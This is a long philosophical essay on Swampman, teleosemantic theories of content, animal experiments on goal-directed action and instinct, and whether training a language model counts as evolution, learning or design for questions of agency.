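Millikan argues that the science of human psychology does not apply to Swampman. Students can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog, because frogs are copies of earlier frogs and selection keeps removing harmful changes. We can learn about people from other people for the same reason. We could also learn a lot about Davidson from Swampman, such as that Davidson plays the piano, but only because their molecules match. Swampman has no such connection to people in general, so if we know that he salivates at food, it is because we know that Davidson does.

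Millikan thinks that belief and desire are also historical kinds, so Swampman has neither. But her argument about species doesn't establish this. Being descended from humans is part of being human, whereas eyes evolved separately in many groups of animals and are all still eyes. Beliefs could be more like eyes. She would answer that an organ is not an eye unless it has a purpose, and that nothing in Swampman has a purpose except relative to an observer's interests. As she puts it, if Swampman's brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking. The dispute then depends on whether purposes have to come from the past.

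### Functions without a past

Several philosophers have tried to base functions on the present while still holding that content depends on functions. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark 2023) concentrates on two of these theories. Timothy Schroeder holds that a thing has a function when a system regulates it towards a goal by detecting and correcting its deviations. An inner state then represents prey if some process keeps adjusting the state to match the presence of prey. Bence Nanay holds that a trait's function is whatever it could do that *would* contribute to the animal's fitness, including the reproduction of its relatives. When someone reaches for a cup, the state guiding the hand represents the cup's position, size and weight because carrying that information would contribute to fitness. Both theories seem to let Swampman's states have content as soon as he exists.

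Hundertmark points out that both theories rely on dispositions, and dispositions depend on conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble because it would dissolve under standard conditions. So we have to ask which conditions matter for content.

If the relevant conditions are the actual ones, animals' mental states lose their content far too easily. In a pitch-dark room, nothing can correct a visual state to match what is there, so Schroeder's theory would imply that the state has no content, although people can have visual images and hallucinations in the dark. On Nanay's theory, the last survivor of a species might be unable to act, because nothing it did could lead to offspring.

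If they are standard conditions instead, we have to say what makes conditions standard for seeing or reaching. They must include light, healthy eyes and working muscles. Hundertmark argues that these are the conditions in which everything works as designed, and that design in living things comes from selection. The theories would then depend on history after all, and Swampman's states would again have no content.

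The second half of this dilemma is less secure than the first. Sugar has standard conditions for dissolving, even though nobody designed it to dissolve. Hundertmark concedes that someone might specify standard conditions for perception without appealing to history, but says defenders of these theories have yet to do it.

Millikan gives a reason to doubt that a creature without a history could act for reasons. Suppose Swampman has a state that it would express with the words "my wife". We might say that the state is about whichever woman Swampman would respond to under suitable conditions. But it would respond to a lookalike from Australia if she moved to Berkeley, as well as to Davidson's wife, and it would fail to respond to his wife in a good disguise. We therefore need a way to decide which conditions are suitable, including whether Swampman may wear glasses or use a telescope and, for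 a state about rabbits, whether its responses in a park full of mechanical rabbits count. For Davidson, we can look at the conditions in which he learned to recognise people and things, but Swampman has never learned to recognise anything.

This is a good argument about thoughts of a particular person, such as a wife, or thoughts of elms and beeches in someone who cannot tell them apart. It is weaker when applied to the water and the bank. Swampman has a state that changes as it gets wet and leads it to dry ground by whatever route is open. It may be unclear exactly what that state represents, but the same is true of a frog's signal. Swampman could have fairly definite reasons for climbing out of a swamp even if it had no definite thoughts about anyone it seems to remember.

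### How long Swampman would have to wait

If Swampman goes to the kitchen for the first time and finds beer in Davidson's fridge, then on Dretske's account it did not go for a reason. The beer is a reward, and rewards can recruit inner states, but it is less clear that this one does. The connection that sent Swampman to the kitchen was already there, and would probably have sent it back the next day even if the beer had changed nothing. If the reward has to explain why the state controls the movement, Swampman could act on its ready-made habits for years without acting for reasons. Anything new that it learned to do, such as finding its way round an unfamiliar supermarket, would count as acting for reasons much sooner.

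Swampman would have desires from the first moment, because Dretske held that desire requires only that rewards can reinforce a creature's behaviour. So it seems that Swampman would want a beer before it could believe that there was one.

Lalor thinks Swampman could have beliefs almost immediately after it appears. Suppose Swampman starts to wave a hand as if to shoo a fly. If there is a fly, Swampman follows it with its eyes and keeps waving; otherwise it stops. Lalor argues that this feedback helps to keep the relevant states going, which is enough to make them about the fly. He compares Swampman to someone who rides a bicycle correctly at the first attempt. But feedback can keep an activity going without explaining why the mechanism behind it exists. If Swampman had appeared in total darkness, the connections in its visual system would still be there a second later, so the fly hardly explains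 why they are there.

Lalor says that, on a purely evolutionary account, Swampman's children would be the first in his line to have mental content. Even this may be too soon, since Swampman and his children are hardly a population on which selection could act.

Swampman could learn from experience, but Millikan and Neander deny that this would help. In their view, evolution has to supply the basic perceptual capacities that learning builds on, so Swampman could only appear to learn, or "replica-learn". If so, it could burn its hand on a stove and avoid stoves for the next 50 years without ever doing so for a reason. This is the least believable result of all, because what happened at the stove explains Swampman's later caution in the same way that the taste of red pellets explains the bird's pecking.

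### Reasons, content and luck

Swampman might seem to show that a creature can have reasons without content, and *Teleosemantics and Swampman* comes close to saying so. It argues that Swampman has beliefs and desires, but that these are neither true nor false. Swampman's inner structures happen to match its surroundings, so we can assign them a "pragmatic" content and say that it opened the door because it expected to see its mother.

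But the bank's being dry can be a creature's reason only if the creature has some state about the dry bank. If the pragmatic content is good enough for this, it is hard to see why it isn't real content. If it isn't good enough, Swampman has no reason. Either way, Swampman is not an example of having reasons without content or content without reasons. The cuckoo chick is a better example, since its states may have content without giving it a reason.

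People disagree about Swampman, which limits what anyone can prove with it. According to a blog post called *Swampman*, the philosopher Bill Lycan wanted to remove it from the literature because some people find it obvious that Swampman has thoughts and others find it obvious that it doesn't. Dennett was also impatient with the example. In 1996 he compared Swampman to a shark born to a cow, and he thought that biologists need not decide what to call an animal that will never exist. Brown (1993), in *Swampman of La Mancha*, notes that if having a mind means being interpretable, Swampman has one as much as we do. This gave Dennett another reason to avoid the question, because his intentional stance would work perfectly on Swampman, but he also held that our meanings derive from natural selection.

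Papineau seems right that an imaginary creature cannot refute a theory of what beliefs in fact are. Such creatures are a bigger problem for Dretske, because he also made a claim about what we are asking when we ask for someone's reasons. Papineau accepts that imaginary cases can reveal the structure of everyday thinking, and the case of the five-minute-old person suggests that our everyday explanations don't depend on what the person has learned.

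Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, proposes using Swampman to illustrate how scientific explanation works, rather than as an example of something that represents. The case helps to show what a creature's history explains. Swampman's present structure is enough to explain why it climbs onto the bank, just as Davidson's would be. But Davidson's past and that of his ancestors also explain why his inner states fit the world so well, whereas Swampman's fit it only by luck.

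## What animal experiments show about instinct and goal-directed action

Experimenters can test whether an animal's behaviour depends on its outcome by changing the outcome and seeing what the animal does. Psychologists call behaviour *goal-directed* if it depends on both what the animal has learned about the outcome and how much the animal currently wants it. Behaviour can serve a purpose very well without being goal-directed in this sense.

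### Rats and spoiled food

The standard test is *outcome devaluation*, which Adams and Dickinson introduced in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises the experiment. Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then paired the pellets with illness for some of the rats by injecting them with lithium chloride when they ate. Over several pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets. Other rats had the same pellets and the same illness, but at separate times. All the rats were then given access to the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others.

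No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned to press less by pressing and then tasting something nasty. Dretske's bird would presumably learn in that way to give up red pellets that turned foul. Pressing had only ever brought these rats pellets they liked. The best explanation is that they pressed less because they had learned that pressing brings pellets, had separately learned that pellets are disgusting, and combined the two.

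This answers Stampe's complaint about Dretske, at least for rats. Stampe wanted an explanation to show what could be said for an act from the agent's point of view, and these rats pressed the lever less once illness had put them off the pellets. The rats also did more than Dretske's account of learning requires. If reward had merely strengthened a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, the illness would have left that connection as strong as before. On Dennett's scale of minds, the rats seem to have gone beyond Skinnerian trial and error, because they pressed less before pressing had turned out badly.

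The result is a problem for Millikan's recent suggestion that mice, and perhaps all nonhuman animals, learn only how to do things. A rat that knew only how to press would seem unable to use what it had learned about the pellets. Millikan could say that knowing how to press includes knowing what pressing leads to, but that is close to having a belief about pressing. The result is less of a problem for McDowell and Korsgaard, since nothing in the experiment suggests that a rat asks itself whether disgust is a good reason to stop.

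### When pressing becomes a habit

A rat's learned lever pressing doesn't always depend on its outcome. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite work by Adams (1982) suggesting that pressing becomes a *habit* after enough training, set off directly by the sight of the lever. A rat may then keep working for pellets it would refuse to eat. López and colleagues also cite a contrary study by Colwill and Triola (2002). People seem to have similar habits. For example, someone who has recently moved house may drive to the old address after a tiring day.

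A rat that presses a lever out of long-standing habit has more of the history that Dretske requires than a beginner does, because reward has recruited an inner state to cause its pressing over many more trials. But its pressing no longer depends much on what it wants. This suggests that such a history isn't enough for acting on a reason, since the habitual rat would otherwise be a very clear case.

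Dretske thought that a belief leads to movement only when the right desire is also present, so he could say that the habitual rat doesn't want pellets and therefore isn't pressing for a reason. That seems right, but learning can't be the difference between the two rats, because both learned to press through reward. They differ in that only the beginner's pressing still depends on what it wants.

Teleosemanticists can easily accept this. If learning creates functions, the habit still has the function of getting food, and the internal state that causes it may still represent the lever. The habit is then like the conditioned blinking in Millikan's example, which has the function of producing smiles although no thought of smiles causes it.

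### Tasting the food again

Balleine and Dickinson then asked how a rat finds out that it no longer wants something. They trained thirsty rats in a single session to press a lever for a sucrose solution, then made them ill once. Rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test pressed less, while the others kept pressing as before. Balleine and colleagues conclude that illness only prepares the rat to find the sucrose disgusting, and that the rat must experience the disgust to learn that sucrose is now bad. They call this *incentive learning*.

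The psychologist Robert Rescorla obtained a different result. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another, and he made them ill once after they ate one of the foods. They then did less of the action that had earned that food, even though they had not tasted it since the illness.

Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close an action is to the food. In their earlier work, rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food. After the illness, these rats pushed the panel less, even without tasting the sucrose again. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing or pulling was the last step before eating.

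To test this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a session in which the sequence earned sucrose, half the rats had an injection immediately and the other half had it six hours later, too late to put them off sucrose. The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action than the others but just as much of the first. In another experiment, all the rats had the injection immediately, and those that then tasted sucrose again did less of the first action than those that drank water instead.

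These results are a problem for Dretske's account of desire. He held that to desire an outcome is to be disposed to have one's behaviour reinforced by it. When the experimenters later let the rats earn sucrose again, the ones injected immediately soon cut back on both actions, so sucrose no longer reinforced them. By Dretske's definition, these rats had stopped wanting sucrose. Yet in the earlier test they had performed the first action as often as the other rats, apparently because they still valued sucrose as they had before the illness. The wanting that drives an action seems to depend on what the rat has learned about the outcome, which can be out of date. Dretske's account leaves out that the rat has to learn what an outcome is worth as well as what to do.

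### Two tests for intentional action

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this kind of experiment into a general standard. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate it as the requirement that an action result from the rational interaction of a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about. This is very close to Davidson's account of acting for a reason, but experiments can test it. An animal that meets the requirement should change what it does if the action stops producing the outcome or if the animal stops wanting the outcome.

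According to Hurley, lever pressing in rats meets both conditions, although the rats may first have to taste the spoiled food again. Running to the place where food arrives meets only one. Rats approach it less as soon as the food loses its value, but they keep approaching even when doing so prevents the food from coming (an *omission schedule*). The same rat can therefore be flexible about means in one activity and inflexible in another, which fits Hurley's view that an animal's reasons may be available only in particular contexts.

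### Chicks that had to walk away from their food

Heyes and Dickinson supported their standard with Hershberger's (1986) experiment on young chickens, reported in *An approach through the looking-glass*. Hershberger put hungry chicks one at a time in a straight alley with a familiar food cup. Whenever the chick moved, a machine moved the cup in the same direction. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick. If such a chick was 10 cm from the cup and walked 10 cm towards it, the cup moved 20 cm away and the gap grew to 20 cm. If the chick walked 10 cm away instead, the cup caught up with it. For the other half, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking twice the usual distance.

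The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food each time. When only the cup moved, the chicks that had to walk away from it succeeded on 35 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for those that could walk towards it. When everything the chick could see moved with the cup, the figures were 22 and 94 percent. In most of the failed trials, the chick chased the cup away from itself.

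Heyes and Dickinson took this to show that approaching food isn't an intentional action in chicks. If a chick walked towards the cup because it believed that this would bring it to the food, so many failures ought to have changed the belief. Hershberger argued instead that the chick intends to see the cup grow larger as it gets closer. On his view, a feedback mechanism then moves its legs automatically, so the chick can choose what to approach but not which steps to take. This is compatible with much of what Heyes and Dickinson say, since they were asking whether the chick has a belief about what its walking achieves.

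Individual results suggest that the chicks learned more than the averages show. In the group where only the cup moved, all but one chick at some point succeeded four times in a row from the farthest starting position. They walked to a piece of glitter tape that marked where they and the cup would meet. Later they began to turn towards the cup too early and drove it away. In the harder condition, one chick succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials by sidestepping with its head up until the tape was directly in front of it, then lowering its head to eat. When it lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the cup away like the others.

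So these chicks could learn a way round the problem but found it hard to stick to once the cup caught their attention. They resemble Sheba, the chimpanzee who pointed to the wrong dish of sweets but chose correctly when numerals replaced the sweets. The chicks' failures show how strongly chicks tend to approach food, but they are weaker evidence that the chicks never understood what would work.

### Allen and Bekoff's objections

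Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff criticised the standard on several grounds, which Heyes and Dickinson set out in their reply. One objection was that the chicks might have kept believing that approaching the cup works, because it still led to food on about 30 percent of trials.

Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal because food always followed the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The signal no longer predicted food, and after a while the pigeon stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking, which cancelled the food. This cycle happened twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened the belief, but instead it started the pecking again. This answer works well for the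 pigeon but less clearly for the chicks, some of which found a method that worked and then spoiled it by turning too soon.

Allen and Bekoff also argued that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because we can always revise some other assumption instead. Heyes and Dickinson agree and give an example. Rats trained while hungry may go on working for the same food when they are thirsty, which makes their behaviour look unintentional. But they do change their behaviour if they have previously had that food and drink while thirsty. A failed test may therefore mean only that the experimenter didn't change what the rat wanted. But Heyes and Dickinson think we still need to say when we would give up an intentional explanation, because people so readily see purposes, even in sunflowers.

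In *Intentionality*, Allen (1995) doubts that we should settle on a definition of aboutness before comparing many species. Chemists recognised gold by its colour and density before they discovered what made it gold. If they had defined it by those properties, they might have misclassified some of it. On this approach, Heyes and Dickinson's tests are a reasonable place to start, but failing them shouldn't rule an animal out for good.

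Allen and Bekoff's remaining complaint was that the tests neglect the animal's evolutionary past and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the tests do this deliberately, because natural selection makes behaviour look sensible in the conditions where it evolved, whether or not the animal has any beliefs about what it is doing. We can tell whether it has such beliefs only in conditions that evolution did not prepare it for. They add that the test of rationality should be applied to the individual's own psychological processes, not to the usefulness of what evolution produced.

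This seems right about the reasons for which an animal acts, and it counts against Price's claim that the kimu climb their hill to avoid predators. Dennett can accept most of it, because he already says that a rationale may exist without anyone having it in mind. It is less damaging to Millikan's theory of content, since evolution could give a state a meaning even if the animal can't reason with it.

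### The digger wasp

For about thirty years, Dennett used the digger wasp *Sphex* to illustrate how mindless clever behaviour can be. The female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to the entrance. She leaves it there while she goes inside, then comes out and pulls it in as food for her young. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the version Dennett quoted, which the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, someone moved the cricket forty times and the wasp never pulled it straight in.

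*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who described it in 1879. Fabre found a wasp that repeated the routine forty times, but in another colony of the same species he found wasps that dragged the cricket straight in after a few repetitions. Wooldridge's probable source, a 1931 book by H. G. Wells and two co-authors, describes an American wasp that also abandoned the routine, a detail Wooldridge left out.

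George and Elizabeth Peckham tested the American wasp on several days. On one day it took its prey straight into the nest after they had moved the prey five times, and on the next after four. On the last day it went back inside seven times before taking the prey straight in. In 1985, Jane Brockmann published a larger study of 31 wasps and moved the prey up to 15 times. Twelve wasps went back inside every time. Ten broke the routine and took the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

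Going back inside may also be more useful than it looks. Some digger wasps turn round in the burrow so they can come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought repositioning the prey each time probably stops it from getting stuck. In another kind of digger wasp, the visits to the nest are real inspections. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends and his wife changed the number of caterpillars in artificial nests and found that, after a single visit, a wasp adjusted how many more she brought according to what she had found. She could look after several nests this way and still act on an inspection the next day.

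Keijzer concludes that the anecdote is misleadingly one-sided. This removes a popular argument that insect behaviour is rigid because it is instinctive. It doesn't show that *Sphex* acts for reasons, since a wasp that stops going inside after a few trials may do so only because the tendency weakens with repetition. To meet Heyes and Dickinson's standard, she would have to stop because going inside no longer helped. The anecdote is no longer a good illustration of Dennett's view, but the view doesn't depend on it, because competence without comprehension can be quite flexible.

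### Whether behaviour divides into learned and inborn

Biologists have long disagreed about whether it makes sense to call any behaviour unlearned. The Austrian biologist Konrad Lorenz thought it did. One of his main examples was the greylag goose, which hooks its bill over an egg that has rolled out of the nest and pulls it back with the same movement every time. Browne explains in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* that Lorenz originally thought such behaviour develops from within as the animal grows.

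The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this idea in 1953. He argued that all behaviour develops through constant interaction between the growing animal and its surroundings, rather than being ready-made in the genes, and that calling behaviour innate discourages people from finding out how it develops. For example, he approved of the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo's suggestion that newly hatched chicks peck because their heartbeat made their heads bob inside the egg.

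In 1965, Lorenz conceded that no piece of behaviour as a whole is innate. But he thought it could hardly be a coincidence that chicks peck in a way that gets them food. He argued that if behaviour fits an animal's surroundings, the information behind the fit must have come from natural selection or from the animal's own learning. To find out which, we have to keep the animal away from experiences that could teach it the behaviour, though not from all experience. The brown-headed cowbird, which grows up in other birds' nests, sings roughly the right song even if it has never heard one. In one group of rivers in the north-western United States, male sticklebacks have had black bellies for about 8,000 years. A female from there still chose a red-bellied male over a black-bellied one five times out of six, as her distant ancestors would have done.

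Lorenz's revised view is useful to Dretske, who also asks what made the behaviour suit the circumstances. If Kuo was right, a chick's own heartbeat helps to explain its pecking, but the chick learned nothing about food from it. So Lehrman's point that all behaviour depends on individual experience does not show that the cuckoo chick *learned* to push eggs. But it makes it harder to classify whole behaviours as learned or unlearned, since most are partly learned and partly unlearned.

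Dhein argues in *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* that Lehrman's criticism applies only to research on how behaviour develops, and that the idea of instinct can still be useful for studying what triggers a behaviour and how it works in the adult animal. Dhein's examples include a 2018 study of desert ants, which measure how far they have walked both by their steps and by the apparent movement of the ground beneath them. When Wolf and colleagues made the two measurements disagree, the ants' route home was often a compromise between them. To explain this, the researchers adapted a model Lorenz had devised for instincts, in which fluid builds up in a tank and then drains away. In their version, the fluid represents the ant's memory of the distance. An ant may thus use what it has just learned without doing anything we would call reasoning.

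Researchers also disagree about whether insects have *cognitive maps*, inner representations of how places are arranged. Dhein (2023) traces this dispute over several decades and denies that confusion about definitions keeps it going. Even if insects have such maps, Heyes and Dickinson would still want to know whether the insects use them rationally.

Lehrman also objected that the word "instinct" encourages bad inferences. Someone who finds that every member of a species behaves in a certain way may assume that the behaviour can't change with experience. Dhein agrees that this doesn't follow, but thinks it can be a reasonable hypothesis to test. Similarly, the cuckoo chick never learned to push eggs out, but we can't infer from this alone whether it could learn to stop.

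### Flexibility without prior learning

If an animal could act flexibly towards a goal without having learned to do so, that would count against Dretske's claim that learning is necessary for acting for reasons. *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks* (Woodruff and Starr, 1978) reports an experiment on chicks that were force-fed from hatching, and so had never approached or pecked at food. They still approached and pecked at a small lit panel if its light regularly came with food, but not if it came with sand. They had learned what the light signalled, but they had not learned to peck by being rewarded for it. This shows how closely learned and unlearned behaviour can be combined, though pecking at a light that cannot be eaten is hardly flexible pursuit of food.

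A better candidate comes from an experiment described in a forum post, *Woods new preprint on object permanence*. Researchers raised chicks in a virtual world where they saw a single moving object and never saw one thing hide another. The chicks became attached to the object, as they normally would to their mother. The researchers then introduced two screens and made the object disappear from view. For at least the first 30 seconds or so, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen it should have been behind.

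The chicks had learned which object to follow, but they hadn't needed to learn that things continue to exist behind screens. If they stood by the screen because they wanted to be near the object and registered where it was, they had something like a reason, and that reason depended partly on something unlearned. Dretske could reply that their attachment to the object was learned, but the attachment doesn't explain why they chose one screen over the other. It is harder to say whether the chicks would have stayed away from the screen if going there had driven the object off, and Hershberger's results give some grounds for doubting that they would.

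We could ask the same about the cuckoo chick. Suppose a device put another egg in the nest whenever the chick pushed one out, and emptied the nest if the chick lay still. If the chick soon lay still, that would show that its pushing depended on what pushing achieved, even though it had never learned to push. But the chick would have had to learn what pushing now led to. An animal can therefore pass Heyes and Dickinson's tests with an unlearned action, but only if it can learn about the results of that action. This supports a weaker requirement than Dretske's, namely that an animal acting for reasons must be able to learn, whether or not it learned the behaviour in question.

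## Whether training is more like evolution, learning or design

The cuckoo chick never learned to push eggs out, but it may still learn what pushing leads to. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is almost the opposite case, because training shaped nearly everything it does but its makers usually stop adjusting its weights before anyone uses it. Dretske, Dennett and the teleosemanticists all care about where behaviour came from, so we have to know what kind of history training is before we can apply their theories to a language model.

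### How engineers make a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that might come next. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a model given "The cat sat on the" might assign some probability to "mat" and some to "aardvark".

In the first phase, *pre-training*, engineers start with random weights and a very large collection of text. The network receives part of a passage and gives each possible next token a probability. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "mat", a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. An algorithm then changes all the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this with other passages until the network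 predicts text very well.

A model trained only in this way isn't much use to talk to. It may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in text. Engineers therefore *fine-tune* it. People or other models rate its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer they prefer. Engineers often use reinforcement learning for this, with a reward based on the ratings. If a computer can check the result, for example by testing whether a program works, the reward can be based on that check instead.

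Finally, the engineers stop training the model and people start using it. Each conversation produces its own *activations*, temporary patterns of activity inside the network, but doesn't change the weights.

### Evolution, learning and design compared

Training resembles evolution in that good results appear without anyone working out how to achieve them. Engineers write the algorithm that adjusts the weights, but they don't choose the weights, and they often cannot tell what a given part of the finished network does. According to Butlin, both processes involve a system that receives inputs from its surroundings and produces outputs that affect them, and the feedback determines which of the system's features persist. The system is a population in evolution and a single network in training.

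If Sober is right, selection explains the make-up of a population but not the traits of any individual in it. Training does explain an individual network's traits, because the network existed before training and would have ended up with different weights if the text or the rewards had been different. In this respect the network is like the bird that learned to eat red pellets, rather than the cuckoo chick, whose behaviour evolved.

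The changes also come about differently. Mutations occur whether or not they would help, and selection then removes most of the harmful ones. In pre-training, the algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty, and adjusts the weight accordingly. No networks compete, so this is more like correcting a pupil's spelling than like natural selection. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, because the network tries various outputs and the better-rewarded ones become more common. Pre-training, like classical conditioning in animals, is therefore a problem for teleosemanticists who think only selection creates functions, but not for those who, like Shea, also count learning from feedback.

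Learning is the better comparison, though an imperfect one. The bird hatched with working eyes and a liking for certain tastes, and only had to learn one habit. A network starts with random weights, so training has to supply what the bird got from evolution as well as what it learned. The bird also learned in the course of its life, and stayed hungry a little longer whenever it pecked at gravel. During pre-training, the only consequence of a bad prediction is a correction to the network's weights.

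People also decide what a network is for, which text it receives and what earns a reward, so training is partly design. Dretske's 1993 claim that artificial intelligence could not be genuine depended on treating design and learning as incompatible. Design does rule out learning in a thermostat, because an engineer made its connections. But a sheepdog still learns to herd when a shepherd decides what it should do and rewards it for doing so. Engineers don't know enough to write down a language model's weights, just as the shepherd could not wire the dog's brain.

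Dretske might reply that the shepherd uses rewards the dog already wants, whereas engineers decide what counts as a reward for the network. But the dog didn't choose its tastes either. Butlin points out that every real capacity for learning comes from natural selection or from design. If the dog's learning is its own despite an inherited liking for meat, it is hard to see why a reward chosen by engineers should prevent the network's learning from being its own.

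### Whether a model learns during a conversation

Butlin counts a network with frozen weights as an agent, but Dretske's account of desire makes this harder to accept. Dretske tied desire to reinforcement, and no outcome can reinforce a frozen network. So on his account, the network would lose its desires when the engineers stopped training it, though it would keep its beliefs.

A model can adapt to what it reads even when its weights are fixed. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who drew small grids out of text characters and marked a position in each. They gave language models some grids labelled with direction words, such as "left" or "north", then tested the models on new grids. The largest model, GPT-3, could name directions in the new grids, even when the experimenters had rotated all the directions by the same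 angle. This is *in-context learning*, which changes a model's activations but not its weights.

Whether this changes an individual's dispositions, and so counts as learning, depends on what we take the individual to be. The system running in the conversation answers differently after the examples than it would have before. One could say that nothing about the network changed, because its weights already disposed it to answer this way after these examples. But we could say the same of a rat, whose brain already disposed it to press a lever more often once pressing had brought food.

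In-context learning changes a model's behaviour only while the examples are in its input. Similarly, some people with brain injuries can't form lasting memories but can still follow a conversation and respond to correction. It would be odd to say they learn nothing during the conversation, so it seems reasonable to call in-context learning a short-lived kind of learning.

Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work by von Oswald and colleagues suggesting that a network can do something like gradient descent, the method engineers use to adjust its weights, while it processes the examples in its prompt. What the network's behaviour changes in response to matters more for whether it acts for reasons. A model that continues a pattern from examples has learned nothing about the results of its own outputs. If it writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries something else, the result of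 its own output has changed what it does. This is much closer to what experimenters look for when they ask whether a rat has learned what pressing a lever achieves.

### A classifier that pursues nothing

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions for action are too easy to meet. They require only that a system learned to respond to an inner state in a certain way, partly because of what that state correlates with. Butlin's example is the image classifier AlexNet.

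After some training, a certain pattern of activity occurs in AlexNet when it is shown a picture of a panda, and this pattern leads the network to give the label "panda" a high probability. The pattern has this effect because it occurred with pictures of pandas in training, so the algorithm tended to preserve the weights that connected it with that label. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions. But although it has a function, as a heart does, it doesn't seem to be trying to achieve anything.

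Dretske could answer that these conditions leave out desire. The bird formed its habit because pecking brought a taste it wanted. AlexNet receives the correct label whatever it does, just as the sea slug received its shock whether or not it withdrew its gill. Perhaps AlexNet has a simple belief about pandas but wants nothing, and so doesn't act. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves open what a network would need in order to want something.

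Butlin thinks an agent's learning must be sensitive to what its outputs lead to. The image classifier AlexNet cannot learn to give a label for the sake of what follows, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. DQN, the network that learned to play Atari games, can do something like this because each move affects what it sees next.

### How an early move gets credit for a later reward

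DQN uses a method called Q-learning. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each situation *s*, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then plays on. After each move, it calculates how far its estimate was out:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action with the highest estimated value there. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system then adds a fraction of the result to its old estimate, and this fraction is called the *learning rate*.

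Suppose a game has two steps. Picking up a key earns nothing, and opening a door with it earns 10 points and ends the game. The learning rate is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and both value estimates start at 0. In the first game, picking up the key changes neither estimate, because there is no reward and the door's value is still 0. Opening the door gives an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the door's value rises by half of that, to 5. In the second game, picking up the key leads to a step with a value of 5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and the key's value rises to 2.25.

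| | Value of picking up the key | Value of opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After one game | 0 | 5 |
| After two games | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After three games | 4.5 | 8.75 |

With more games, the values approach 9 and 10. Suppose the system could instead take a coin, which earns 3 points and ends the game. The coin brings more immediate reward than the key, but after three games the key has the higher value, so the system picks it up. It does this because keys have led to open doors. Butlin calls such behaviour *instrumental*.

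Butlin counts systems that learn by R-Max or by Monte Carlo control as agents. R-Max keeps tables of what each action leads to and how rewarding each situation is, and looks several steps ahead before it acts. Monte Carlo control plays many games and averages the total reward that followed each action, without recording what the action led to. Butlin doesn't count a program that plans a route using a map from its programmer, because it has learned nothing. He also doesn't count a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because playing one machine doesn't change the situation it faces next.

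Butlin's conclusion about slot machines is doubtful. A rat choosing between two levers faces a fairly similar problem, and the devaluation experiments suggest that it can press one for a reason. Butlin could reply that pressing a lever does change the rat's situation, because it produces food for the rat to collect.

Butlin also says that his account of goals isn't meant to capture what psychologists call goal-directed behaviour. If opening the door stopped earning points, a Q-learning system would keep picking up keys until enough unrewarded games had lowered both values, much like a rat that presses a lever out of habit. If its weights were frozen, it would never stop. R-Max could change its plan as soon as its table of rewards changed, just as the rats pressed less once they had learned that the pellets were disgusting. An agent in his sense may therefore still not be acting on what it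 currently wants.

### Models that learn to predict and then earn rewards

Engineers could train a second network to copy DQN by showing it thousands of situations and the moves DQN made in them. The copy might play exactly as well, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent. DQN picks up the key because doing so earned it points. The copy, whose own moves had no consequences during training, picks it up because that was the correct answer in its training data.

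A language model that has only been pre-trained is in a similar position. The people who wrote its training text often wrote to persuade someone or sell something, but the model never learned from whether they succeeded. Its predictions in training had no effect on the text it received next. When people use the model, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, but it did not learn in training to take advantage of this. Butlin concludes that such models are not agents. He adds that looking ahead would not make them agents if they did it only to predict the next word better.

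Butlin mentions that engineers fine-tuned the model InstructGPT by reinforcement learning but doesn't say whether this made it an agent. His account seems to imply that it could have. Each token of an answer changes the input for the next, and the reward depends on the whole answer. A model can therefore learn to begin an answer in a way that makes a good ending more likely, just as the game-playing system learned to pick up the key.

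But we could also treat the whole answer as one output. The model then gets a question, gives an output and receives a reward, and the next question doesn't depend on that output. Under this description, the model is no more an agent than the program that plays slot machines. Butlin's account gives no basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

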